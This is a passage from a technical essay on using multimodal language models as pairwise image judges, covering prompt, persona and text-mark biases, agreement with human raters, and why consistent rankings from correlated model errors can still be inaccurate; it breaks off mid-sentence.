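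Warning the model to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. In the single-image test, a black border raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 10.4% with the standard prompt and 10.1% with the warning. The judges were rating how well images matched an instruction, so they could mistake written words for evidence of a match. The effect on judgements of beauty or safety may differ.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested newer models on a different task. Their 26 judges gave scores from 1 to 10 to written answers about one image. Two of the nine tests added text that shouldn't affect the score, either a detailed caption in the question or words placed on the image. If a score changes from y to ŷ, its stability is

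1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

Average stability was 0.856 with the caption and 0.874 with words on the image. For an answer that originally scored 7, this is a change of about 0.9 and 0.8 points, respectively. Much of this could be random, because the average variance between repeated runs was 0.8, which means two runs would typically differ by about one point. But LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model trained to judge, showed almost no variation between runs, and its stability was still only 0.824 with the caption and 0.864 with words on the image. The added text does seem to have changed this model's scores. The measure doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, and the study didn't apply these tests to pairs of images.

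Models may react to added text partly because they rely on text more than on images. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose between two written answers to a question about an image. On one set, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time when it was given the image and 65.5% when it wasn't. A model comparing two images can answer from text alone only if the images have different captions, which is a good reason to leave captions out.

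Projects can also screen images for marks before comparing them. The reviewers for *ValueGround* (2026), a test of how models connect images with cultural values, checked each pair for visible text, flags, ticks and crosses. If cropping out a mark would remove too much of the image, a program can test the mark's effect by adding a copy first to one image in a pair and then to the other.

### An assumed viewer

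Some studies, including the Seoul robot study, ask the model to answer as a particular person. This persona is part of the question if the aim is to estimate how older women see a street, but it is a framing if the aim is a general ranking. Leaving it out doesn't guarantee a neutral viewpoint.

In a study of urban safety, Beneduce and colleagues showed four models the same 1,530 street images and changed only the opening sentence of the prompt, which set the persona. The table gives the share of images that each model called unsafe when it answered as a man and as a woman. The last two columns give the average and lowest rank correlations, across 11 personas, between rankings of the 56 cities by unsafe share with and without a persona.

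| Model | Man | Woman | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 8.9% | 12.6% | 0.74 | 0.54 (Native American) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.7% | 43.3% | 0.93 | 0.84 (elderly) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23.7% | 31.2% | 0.94 | 0.88 (Native American) |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 46.5% | 0.90 | 0.77 (woman) |

Race also had large effects. Qwen called 21.6% of the images unsafe with no persona and 44.0% when answering as a Black viewer, while Gemini's share fell by about two percentage points. For all four models, the answers given without a persona agreed more with those given as a man than with those given as a woman. The study had no human answers by group for these images, so these results don't show that the personas match real groups.

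The models labelled one image at a time, so much of the effect may disappear when they compare pairs. If a persona only raises the threshold for calling a street safe, many labels change, but the safer of two streets stays the same. Most changed labels went in one direction, and the city rankings changed much less than the shares of images labelled unsafe, which both fit this explanation.

But a persona may also change what the model looks for. When models gave different answers as a man and as a woman, they cited isolation, poor lighting and a lack of pedestrians more often as a woman. That could reverse the choice between a tidy, deserted street and a shabby, busy one. da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, found a similar pattern in about 60,000 answers from each of two models. Personas changed the models' descriptions of city scenes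 only slightly but had more effect on their justifications for their judgements. City averages can't settle the question, because they can stay stable while individual streets change places in the ranking. The direct test is to have models compare the same pairs with no persona and with several personas.

### Reporting a ranking across several wordings

A project can measure the effect of wording by showing the judge the same 200 pairs with two wordings, asking about each pair twice with each wording and keeping the images in the same order. As with swapped images, if the answers are independent, subtracting the average repeat disagreement from the disagreement between wordings gives the average squared difference between an image's chances of winning under the two wordings. If repeats disagree on 8% of pairs and the two wordings disagree on 17%, the result is 0.09. Its square root is 0.3,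 so an image's chance of winning typically differs by about 30 percentage points between wordings.

Each test should change only one thing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts for judging text. One prompt listed helpfulness, correctness and completeness as criteria, while the other left out the list and also told the model to think step by step. If the prompts give different results, the cause could be the criteria, the reasoning or the tone.

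For the final ranking, it is best to choose perhaps five wordings before seeing any results, ask about the same pairs with each, and fit separate scores for each wording. The report can then give every image's average score and its highest and lowest rank. Suppose an image's five scores are 40, 60, 90, 100 and 110 Elo points above the average image. Its mean is 80, and a 95% interval based on the spread between wordings runs from about 44 to 116. More comparisons with the same five wordings would reduce the random error in each score, but wouldn't remove the spread between wordings. Pooling all the answers in TrueSkill would hide this spread, because σ would keep falling as answers accumulated.

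The interval assumes the five wordings are typical of those other people might use for the same attribute. Wordings for different attributes need separate rankings, since an average of "beautiful" and "well composed" measures neither. The report should include the full text of every prompt, with any persona or captions given to the judge, so that others can repeat the comparisons.

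## How often model choices match human choices

Picking the same image as people in 75% of pairs may be a poor or excellent result for a model, depending on how often people agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer the same image. Two random people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Even a judge that always picks the more popular image matches a random person only 80% of the time.

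Agreement is higher when the reference is a panel's majority, because a majority is more predictable than one person. The table continues the example.

| Reference | One person's agreement with it | Agreement of a judge that always picks the more popular image |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 68% | 80% |
| Majority of five random people | 77% | 94% |

A model that scores 80% is therefore as good as possible against single votes, but only slightly better than an ordinary person against panels of five. To compare the model with people fairly, a project can have six people judge each pair, compare each person with the majority of the other five, and then compare the model with the same groups of five. Including a person's own vote in the majority would inflate the human score. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about five percentage points.

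*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on what counts as a correct answer. The study took comparison figures from computer vision papers and asked 21 models which of two to four outputs was best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The correct answer was the output that was claimed to be best in the source paper, which was always that paper's own method or a variant of it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 68.6% of 309 questions, compared with 32.2% expected from guessing.

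Two people who knew the field answered 126 of the same questions without seeing the methods' names. On the 88 questions that both answered, one chose the authors' winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, and they agreed with each other 70.5% of the time. Gemini therefore did about as well as a person, although the comparison is rough because the people could skip questions. It scored 80.9% where both people chose the authors' winner and 60.0% where at least one chose something else, so some of its apparent errors were on questions with debatable answers.

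### How the choice of pairs changes the score

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 40 clear pairs, 75% of 40 moderately close pairs and 50% of 20 pairs that are almost tied. Its accuracy is 78% on all 100 pairs, 85% without the near-ties and 95% on the clear pairs alone.

Measured agreement between models and people varies widely. *AesCode* (2026) compares people's choices between designs with the order given by an automatic visual score. People agreed with the score on 66.7% of pairs when the two designs' scores differed by less than 5% of the scale, 80.0% when they differed by 5% to 15%, and 93.8% when the gap was larger. In *EZCAM* (2026), a study of automated photography, a combination of three models that score beauty agreed with people 88% of the time, counting only the 1,609 judgements in which a person clearly preferred one image.

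If people judge two images to be equal but the model has to pick one, its answer can't match theirs. Most studies exclude these pairs, which is reasonable as long as they say how many they excluded.

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes keeping only pairs with at least three raters and at least 60% agreement, and dropping those marked as ambiguous. If agreement means the share of raters who chose the winner, and ties aren't allowed, the 60% rule removes no pairs with three or five raters, because even a 3–2 split is 60%. In the proposal's trial data, a rule that always picks the first item scores highly because of how the pairs were built. Test results should therefore include the scores of such simple rules next to the judge's.

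### Choosing between generated images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, includes 1,000 pairs of images generated from text and 1,000 pairs of edited images. The pairs were filtered in two ways. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which generator made which image. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model judge matched the annotators' majority.

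| Judge | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| Agreement between annotators | 95.3 | 96.3 |

Before annotation, nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the team dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the models' answers agreed. After annotation, it dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely, had no clear preference on average, or tied in their votes. About half of the annotated pairs remained. Because this filtering removed pairs that were easy for models and pairs that were hard for people, the gap of about 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and people is almost certainly wider than it would be on a random sample of pairs.

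The first filter may also have affected the order of the judges. The nine models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the test leaves out many pairs on which those four agreed.

Judges agreed with people up to 12 points less often when both images came from the same generator. Agreement on these pairs is probably a better guide to how well a judge would rank individual photographs, because the judge can't rely on one generator being generally better than the other.

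### Experts' favourites in a set of images

Hu and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted the two answers separately, so a judge that always picks the first image scores 50%. Other tests require the judge to be right in every order. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (Feng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) asked models to name both the best and the worst image in a set. It has 400 sets of about three images each, 1,195 images in total, made up of fine art, photographs and illustrations. The images in each set show similar subjects, and ten experts judged each set to establish the right answer.

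A model passed a set only if it named both images correctly in three random orders, so the pass rate reflects both accuracy and stability. The best of 20 multimodal models passed 26.5% of the sets, while the experts scored 68.9%. If that model's answers in the three orders were independent and all sets were equally difficult, its accuracy in a single order would be about 64%, because 0.64³ is about 0.26. Without those assumptions, its average accuracy in a single order could be anywhere from 26.5%, if it was wrong in all three orders on every set it failed, to 75.5%, if it was right in two of the three orders on those sets.

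The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the experts faced the same test. The benchmark's abstract mentions the three orders only for the models. If the experts judged each set once, the model's accuracy on a comparable test could be close to their 68.9%, or higher. If they also had to be right three times, the gap is as large as it looks. Guessing would pass a set of three images only about once in 216 attempts, so in either case the model clearly predicts the experts' taste better than chance.

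The 26.5% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. Models did worst on illustrations, and their answers became less stable as the sets grew. Training on 2,000 expert examples brought a model with 35 billion parameters close to the performance of an open model with 397 billion.

*PixelBench* (November 2026) had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, rate pixel art from 0 to 100, one work at a time rather than in pairs. For each task, the study compared the model's order of twelve works with people's average order using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average τ was 0.53, which means the model and people put about 76% of pairs in the same order if there are few ties. Showing the model a reference image for the same task raised τ to 0.56, a difference within the margin of error.

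### Street images before and after calibration

In the UrbanAlign study, Zhang and colleagues used human votes to weight the item scores that GPT-4o gave each street. For each new pair, the program set the weights using similar pairs that people had already judged, a step the researchers call calibration. The table shows pair accuracy in per cent. "One set of weights" is a simpler method that uses the same weights for every pair. The last column shows how often two halves of the human voters agreed.

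| Quality | Plain question | Item scores, uncalibrated | One set of weights | Full calibration | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 61.9 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Beautiful | 62.9 | 63.9 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 82.9 |
| Lively | 49.4 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 69.4 | 78.4 |
| Wealthy | 60.2 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 74.0 | 85.7 |
| Boring | 48.7 | 38.9 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| Depressing | 57.3 | 42.9 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 86.7 |

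Full calibration appears to raise average accuracy from 56.7% for the plain question to 72.2%, but the two methods were probably not tested on the same pairs. The calibrated percentages are consistent with 43 to 50 test pairs per quality, since those totals give whole numbers of correct answers. For safety, 81.6% is 40 out of 49, and the study's table of confidence intervals also lists 49 pairs. By the same reasoning, the percentages for the plain question are consistent with 70 to 84 pairs, and its 61.9% for safety is 52 out of 84. Neither range matches the 83 to 260 test pairs reported in the study's text.

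Counting the pairs that people called equal, each smaller set is 60% the size of the larger one. The study describes a confidence-based filter set to 0.6, which would explain the difference. If so, the results for the calibrated method cover only the pairs with the highest confidence, while the results for the plain question cover all of them.

The simpler method is easier to compare with the plain question, because both sets of results are consistent with the same numbers of pairs. It averaged 61.2%, 4.5 points higher than the plain question. Full calibration also depended heavily on its settings. It averaged 58.4% with the same default settings for every quality, and 72.2% after the researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a separate set of pairs and chose the best for each quality. That gain is surprisingly large for a change in settings alone, so it would be worth repeating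 the test on new pairs.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method has reached the human limit on safety, since the model's accuracy and the rate of human agreement are both about 82%. But the human figure covers 1,950 pairs, while the model's test pairs come from a set of 1,412 in which one answer had a clear majority. People would agree more often on those pairs, so the human limit for them would be higher. The model's accuracy on safety is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 69% to 92%.

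Disagreement between people can't explain all of GPT-4o's failures on the plain question. The human column shows that people agreed more about which street was more depressing or more boring than about which was safer, yet GPT-4o did worse on the first two.

### Why matching choices can have different reasons

A model can often choose the same image as people but for a different reason. Suppose people choose between generated portraits by how natural the hands look, while a model chooses by colour. Good image generators tend to get both right, so the portrait with better hands might also have better colours in 80% of pairs. The model would then match people 80% of the time without looking at hands. It would disagree with people whenever the two qualities conflict, and its accuracy would fall sharply if a new generator made portraits with good colours but six-fingered hands.

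Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, compared human and model ratings of generated images. More than 40 AI researchers judged pairs of images on overall quality and six attributes: aesthetics, visual artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024), rated the same pairs.

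In people's choices, overall quality correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which was closely linked to overall quality in Claude's choices. People also tended to prefer the same image on related attributes, such as composition and requested objects, while GPT-4o's answers on different attributes were barely related. The researchers conclude that models match people's overall choices well but relate the attributes differently.

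GPT-4o's overall ratings agreed only modestly with people's, with a correlation of 0.46 and a κ of 0.18. By comparison, when college students rated some of the same images, their κ with the AI researchers was between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the attribute.

GPT-4o's weak links between attributes may also be partly a result of noise. Random errors in two ratings lower the correlation between them:

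observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each rating's variance that aren't noise. If two attributes have a true correlation of 0.8 and half the variance in each rating is noise, the observed correlation is only 0.4. People's links may in turn be too strong, because each person rated every attribute of a pair and may have let a general impression affect all the answers.

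Vu and colleagues tested the reasons more directly. For six of their judges, they replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?" The judges lost only 1.6 to 8.7 points of accuracy, keeping 86% to 97% of it. With blank images, their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The judges therefore used the images, but the criterion made little difference to their choices.

The models may still have considered the criterion, because the output with the sharpest edges is often also the best overall. The human raters didn't answer the general question, so it is unclear how much accuracy people would have lost. Testing pairs in which the criteria conflict would resolve both questions. For streets, a project could select pairs in which one street is greener and the other better maintained, then compare the model's choices with people's on those pairs alone.

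*AUV-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify what is wrong with a design. The test covers recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and uses app and website designs, some of which the researchers deliberately made worse. The models often recognised the worse design, and their overall scores agreed moderately with those of professional designers. But the best model gave a fully correct diagnosis, including which design principle was broken and where, in only 24.7% of cases.

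### Which qualities models judge best

GPT-4o is out of date, but it was used in several of these tests, so its results show which qualities were easier for the same model to judge. The first three rows come from a separate experiment by Parthasarathy and colleagues, in which the model answered yes or no about one image at a time. The other rows come from the plain street comparisons. Guessing gives about 50% in every row, and the last column shows how much of the gap between guessing and the human figure GPT-4o closed.

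| Question | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 75.2 | 99 | 51% |
| Is the image in the stated style? | 61.8 | 79 | 41% |
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 51.6 | 78.2 | 6% |
| Which street is more beautiful? | 62.9 | 82.9 | 39% |
| Which street is safer? | 61.9 | 81.6 | 38% |
| Which street is more boring? | 48.7 | 85.5 | none |

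The model did best on the position of objects, which is a visible fact. In the same study's pair comparisons, GPT-4o similarly agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present. Newer models also do well when an error is easy to point to. In the test by Hu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro matched people on 84.6% of text-heavy edits, compared with 68.5% of edits that combined several pictures.

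Technical faults are harder for models to detect, especially small ones such as the slight deformations that open models missed in *WeGenBench*. In the anatomy test, models often judged that a person running or kicking a ball had an impossible body. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their final answers didn't improve. LLaVA, a small open model, reached only 57.6% after being trained for the task.

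How often models agree with people on taste depends on whose taste it is and how similar the images are. In *Undertone* (2026), six open models rated photographs, and their average ratings had a rank correlation with people's average ratings of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.61 on another. If the ratings follow bell curves, the models' averages put about 82% and 72% of pairs in the same order as people's averages. The images in *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* are harder to separate because each set shows similar subjects, and a model passes a set only if it names both the best and the worst image in all three orders. Its low pass rate therefore doesn't contradict the high correlations in *Undertone*.

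Agreement with people varies most for social impressions. GPT-4o was about as good at judging which street looked safer as which was more beautiful, but it did no better than chance at judging which was livelier or more boring. Visible features such as lighting or well-kept buildings can make a street look safer, while boredom depends more on what is missing. Newer models may match human choices more often, but consistent answers don't establish that they do. In the Seoul robot study, two 2026 models gave very consistent answers about the humanoid robot but chose it far less often than people did.

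### Whose choices should count

Researchers have used very different groups of people as the reference for human choices. Specialists from art academies judged the Chinese paintings, *Undertone* uses the average of many raters, and Place Pulse relied on online volunteers. A model that matches one of these groups may not match another, so the right group depends on what the ranking is for. A photography prize might use experts, while a shop choosing product pictures should ask its customers.

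Popularity is a poor substitute for expert or public judgments of quality if people click on images they don't admire. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* proposes testing whether models trained to predict likes, saves or viewing time can also predict experts' choices. If they predict popularity well but expert choices badly, the two are different qualities. A project that collects both expert labels and public votes should keep them separate. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, for example, has expert labels and a public website where visitors vote on images. According to ACTION, a cybersecurity research institute, those votes feed into the benchmark. If they changed the reference answers, a model could score higher by matching visitors better, even if it matched experts no better than before.

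Combining groups can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose 40 residents and 60 visitors compare two streets for safety. If 70% of residents choose A and 70% of visitors choose B, A gets 46 votes and B gets 54. A rule that drops pairs with less than 60% agreement would remove this one, although both groups had a clear preference. Residents and visitors would mostly agree on the remaining pairs, and a model could score well on those while consistently matching the visitors' choices where the groups disagree. Reporting agreement separately for each group, before any filtering, avoids this problem.

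When a ranking affects where a city spends money, the judgments of the residents it affects should count most. The Place Pulse volunteers judged streets in 56 cities from photographs, and most had probably never walked down them. Calibrating a model to their votes makes it better at reproducing their impressions, including any prejudice about poor neighbourhoods. Zhang and colleagues warn that automated maps of perception could reinforce stereotypes without community involvement. They recommend using the maps to find streets that need repairs, not to rank neighbourhoods in ways that could lead to discrimination.

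Residents' choices could serve as the reference instead. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their model on about 270 to 850 pairs per quality, with at least two votes on each pair. A city could ask residents to judge that many pairs for one or two qualities, then use a few hundred more to check whether the calibrated model agrees with residents as often as residents agree with each other.

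## Why a consistent ranking can still be wrong

When a ranking is built from many weak judgements, more comparisons bring it closer to the truth if the judge's errors are independent of one another, because independent errors average out. We have to measure whether a language model's errors are independent, and the measurements so far mostly suggest that they aren't.

### Random errors and recurring errors

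Suppose a model picks the safer of two streets 60% of the time. If every answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of 25 answers about a pair is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But a model can also reach 60% by always being right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the other 40%, perhaps because it treats every leafy street as safe. This model gives the same answer all 25 times, so the majority is still right on only 60% of pairs.

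Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many independent answers k correlated answers are worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. The two models in the Seoul robot study repeated their answers to identical questions about 82% of the time. If a judge that repeatable were right 60% of the time, r would be about 0.63, because it would disagree with itself on 18% of pairs instead of the 48% expected from independent answers. Its 25 answers would then be worth about 1.6 independent ones, and asking further times would hardly raise that number.

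TrueSkill's σ falls whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. Suppose a judge compares two new images, A and B, ten times, and A shows the safer street. If the judge errs at random and A wins six times, each σ falls from 8.33 to about 3. If the judge picks B all ten times, each σ falls to 5.0, B's mean rises to 34.3 and A's drops to 15.7. Under TrueSkill, the probability that B has the higher latent score is then 99.6%. This is a reasonable description of the judge's preference, since the judge would very likely pick B again in an eleventh comparison. But the update uses only the judge's choices, not the streets' actual safety, so 99.6% isn't the probability that B is the safer street.

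### Ranking Tanzanian villages by wealth

A study of satellite images shows that a ranking can be much more consistent than it is accurate. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare images of 608 places in Tanzania. A national survey from 2015–16 had covered 12 to 22 households in each place and produced a wealth index from assets such as bicycles, televisions and access to water. The index is a good reference for checking the ranking because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images.

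The researchers began with loose questions such as "Which image is wealthier?", which gave inconsistent or ambiguous answers. Their final prompt asked for a one-line verdict and listed what to look for: infrastructure quality, the number of floors in buildings, greenery or well-maintained areas, and amenities such as paved roads and power lines. Listing criteria can make answers more consistent even if the criteria don't track wealth, so any improvement in consistency didn't guarantee that the ranking measured wealth better.

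GPT-4o compared all 184,528 pairs. The researchers excluded 26,757 of them (14.5%) because the model gave no usable answer even after a retry, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining 157,771. The ranking contradicted fewer than 5% of those answers. The answers contained 155,546 three-image cycles, which the researchers put at about 2% of the maximum possible. GPT-4o was very consistent by these measures, but its ranking matched the survey only moderately well.

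| Method | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's comparisons | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Statistical model using features that experts had identified | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Neural network trained on survey data | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

If wealth and the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.56 means the ranking put about 70% of pairs in the same order as the survey. But it matched 95% of GPT-4o's own answers. More comparisons would have helped very little, because each image already had about 519 usable ones.

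Errors in the survey explain part of the gap. The survey shifts each site's coordinates slightly to protect privacy, and some places may have changed by the time the satellite images were taken. But the neural network reached 0.78 against the same index, so satellite images must contain more information about wealth than GPT-4o's ranking captured. The network did have the advantage that it was trained on survey data and its images covered a wider area around each site.

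The prompt may have caused some of the errors. Sarmadi and colleagues describe places that GPT-4o ranked as poor but the survey found wealthy. These places were densely built, with small-scale layouts and little greenery, and the prompt had told the model to treat greenery as a sign of wealth. If that instruction caused the errors, the model would make the same error in every comparison involving such a place.

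The ranking could still be useful for some purposes. It identified the poorest fifth of places better than the statistical model did, but less well than the neural network. It was the worst of the three at identifying the richest fifth.

### What the excluded pairs do to the cycle rate

The 2% figure covers only pairs that GPT-4o answered in the required form. The program treated an answer as unresolved if it named both images or neither. That would include answers where the model couldn't choose between the images, but also clear answers such as "Image 1 is wealthier than Image 2". Unresolved answers were concentrated on certain images. The median image had 77 unresolved comparisons, and one had 333, more than half of its total.

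We can estimate how much the exclusions matter by assigning random winners to the excluded pairs. When the lower-ranked image wins, almost every image ranked between the two completes a cycle. If the excluded pairs were 30 places apart on average, they would add about 390,000 cycles and raise the total to about 6% of the maximum. If they were as far apart as random pairs, about 200 places on average, the total would exceed a quarter of the maximum. The true effect depends on how many exclusions were close pairs and how many were badly formatted answers. A study can avoid the problem by reporting the cycle rate twice, once without the excluded pairs and once with random winners for them.

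The researchers also misinterpreted their test for position bias when they concluded that order had no significant effect. GPT-4o chose the first image in 51% of the resolved comparisons, and chance would almost never produce such an imbalance in so many comparisons (p = 1.5 × 10⁻²²). The average bias is small, but the model saw each pair in only one order, so the study can't show how many individual answers would have flipped if the images had been swapped.

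### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking several different models should help if they make different errors. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 2.6.

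The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

The nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous questions may explain some of these errors but probably not all. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers barely changed the result, and having the models write out their reasoning made their errors slightly more alike. On pairwise choices between written answers, the format closest to image comparison, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 judges and did worse than its best member.

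Two other text studies found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were generally accurate. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel's remaining errors more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

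*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, also provides some evidence from visual material. Two models scored the same visual outputs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 over 1,428 cases. On 24 visual outputs that people also scored, the main judge's correlation with people was −0.26. With so few outputs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.16, still far below 0.87. On 24 text outputs, the same judge's correlation with people was 0.79.

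Two models can agree closely and still be wrong if they share a preference unrelated to the attribute. Suppose 36% of the variance in each model's scores comes from the attribute, 54% from the shared preference, and 10% from errors specific to each model. The two sets of scores then correlate at 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90, but each correlates with the attribute at only √0.36 = 0.60. If the shared preference accounted for the whole 90%, the models would still correlate at 0.90, but their scores would be unrelated to the attribute. Checking whether models agree can therefore reveal a problem with their scores, but it can't confirm that the scores are accurate.

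### A survey study with outside checks

DiGiuseppe and Flynn (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons*, found very high agreement between models, but also checked it against other evidence. About 1,400 Americans had explained in a few sentences how interest rates rise and fall. Six models each made about 28,000 comparisons, choosing the answer in each pair that showed more knowledge, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into scores. The scores from every pair of models correlated above 0.87, and 96% to 99% of the triples the researchers checked were consistent.

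These figures alone can't rule out a shared preference for long or well-written answers. DiGiuseppe and Flynn argue that a bias matters in pairwise comparisons only if it changes which answer wins. That is true, but a preference for good prose will change the winner whenever a fluent answer is compared with a slightly more knowledgeable one that has bad spelling. If all six models share this preference, their scores will still agree.

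The better evidence comes from outside the models. People who correctly answered factual questions about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had higher scores. The researchers also asked respondents who had given expert-level answers to judge 300 of the pairs. The four larger models matched these experts' choices well, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) above 0.8, while the two smallest did worse. This human check isn't fully independent, because the researchers used the models' ratings to find the experts. Five of the top 20 respondents had also used AI to write their answers, which the researchers removed from the data.

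The models agreed less when DiGiuseppe and Flynn asked them about a different attribute, how uncertain people were about the economic effects of government action. A good result for one attribute therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same models and method.

### Why more comparisons can't separate quality from bias

It might seem possible to estimate a shared preference from the comparisons themselves and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this doesn't work if each item has its own score and a fixed value of the feature that sways the judge. Leaving position aside, their model is

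log-odds of A beating B = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B),

where θ is the attribute, x is the feature, such as greenery, and c is how strongly that feature biases the judge. Suppose street A has a θ of 1 and no greenery, street B has a θ of 0.5 and an x of 1, and c is 0.8. The log-odds of A winning are 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the judge favours B. But an unbiased judge would give exactly the same answers if B's θ were 1.3. In general, adding δx to every item's θ and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can tell the two explanations apart. Position bias is different because the program can swap the images, whereas a street's greenery is the same in every comparison.

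Xu and colleagues tested this with text. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c, but comparing two versions of the same content did, one terse and one padded with empty elaboration. Both versions have the same θ, which cancels in the comparison, so the result depends only on c and the order of the two versions. An image project could do the same by comparing each photograph with a brightened copy. The edit must leave the attribute being ranked unchanged. For a ranking of street safety, brightening is suitable because it doesn't make the street safer, whereas adding trees might.

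How much this bias matters depends on the model doing the judging. In a test with known right answers, Xu and colleagues asked models to find the best five of 30 items, some of which contained empty elaboration. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, found 50% of the best items when the researchers ignored the bias and 82% when they corrected for it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all five without any correction. The correction assumes that the feature causing the bias is unrelated to quality, and it makes the ranking worse when that is false. On a set of news summaries where longer ones were better, correcting for length lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

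### Ranking systems and ranking single images

Validation studies often report how well a judge ranks a handful of image generators. That ranking can look excellent even if the judge is poor at comparing single images. *CrossTimeEdit* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that edits a recent street photograph to show how the street looked about a decade earlier. The study used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite both to train the model and to score its results, then checked the scores against the judgments of 15 volunteers, who compared the outputs of 11 systems in 275 pairs, with three votes on each pair.

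Gemini's average scores ranked the four systems compared on generating street views in the same order as human preference did, a rank correlation of 1.000. But four systems have only 24 possible orders, so a random order would match 4% of the time. These four were also very easy to separate, with win rates of 64%, 30%, 14% and 0% against all the other systems. The reported wins imply that people preferred the higher-ranked system in 29 of the 30 comparisons between two of the four. On eight image-editing systems, several of which were much closer together, the correlation was 0.84, and Gemini's order matched the volunteers' for 22 of the 28 pairs of systems.

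As in other rankings of generators, the judge's errors average out over many images. Suppose one system's images are better than another's by a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise in the judge's scores. The judge then gives the better image the higher score only 56% of the time. But if the noise were independent across this study's 1,094 test images, the judge's average scores would put the two systems in the right order more than 99.9% of the time.

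Lu and colleagues report agreement only for whole systems. They could have estimated it directly for single images, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, by comparing Gemini's scores with the volunteers' majority on each of the 275 pairs. Agreement on single images can be low. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a different judge marked individual outputs as correct or incorrect. On 415 image outputs, it agreed with people 66.5% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.28.

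### A fuller account of uncertainty

σ measures how much a score might change with more answers from the same judge to the same question. A project usually wants to know more than that, such as whether the ranking would hold with another reasonable wording or another model. If these sources of variation are independent, the standard error of an image's score is

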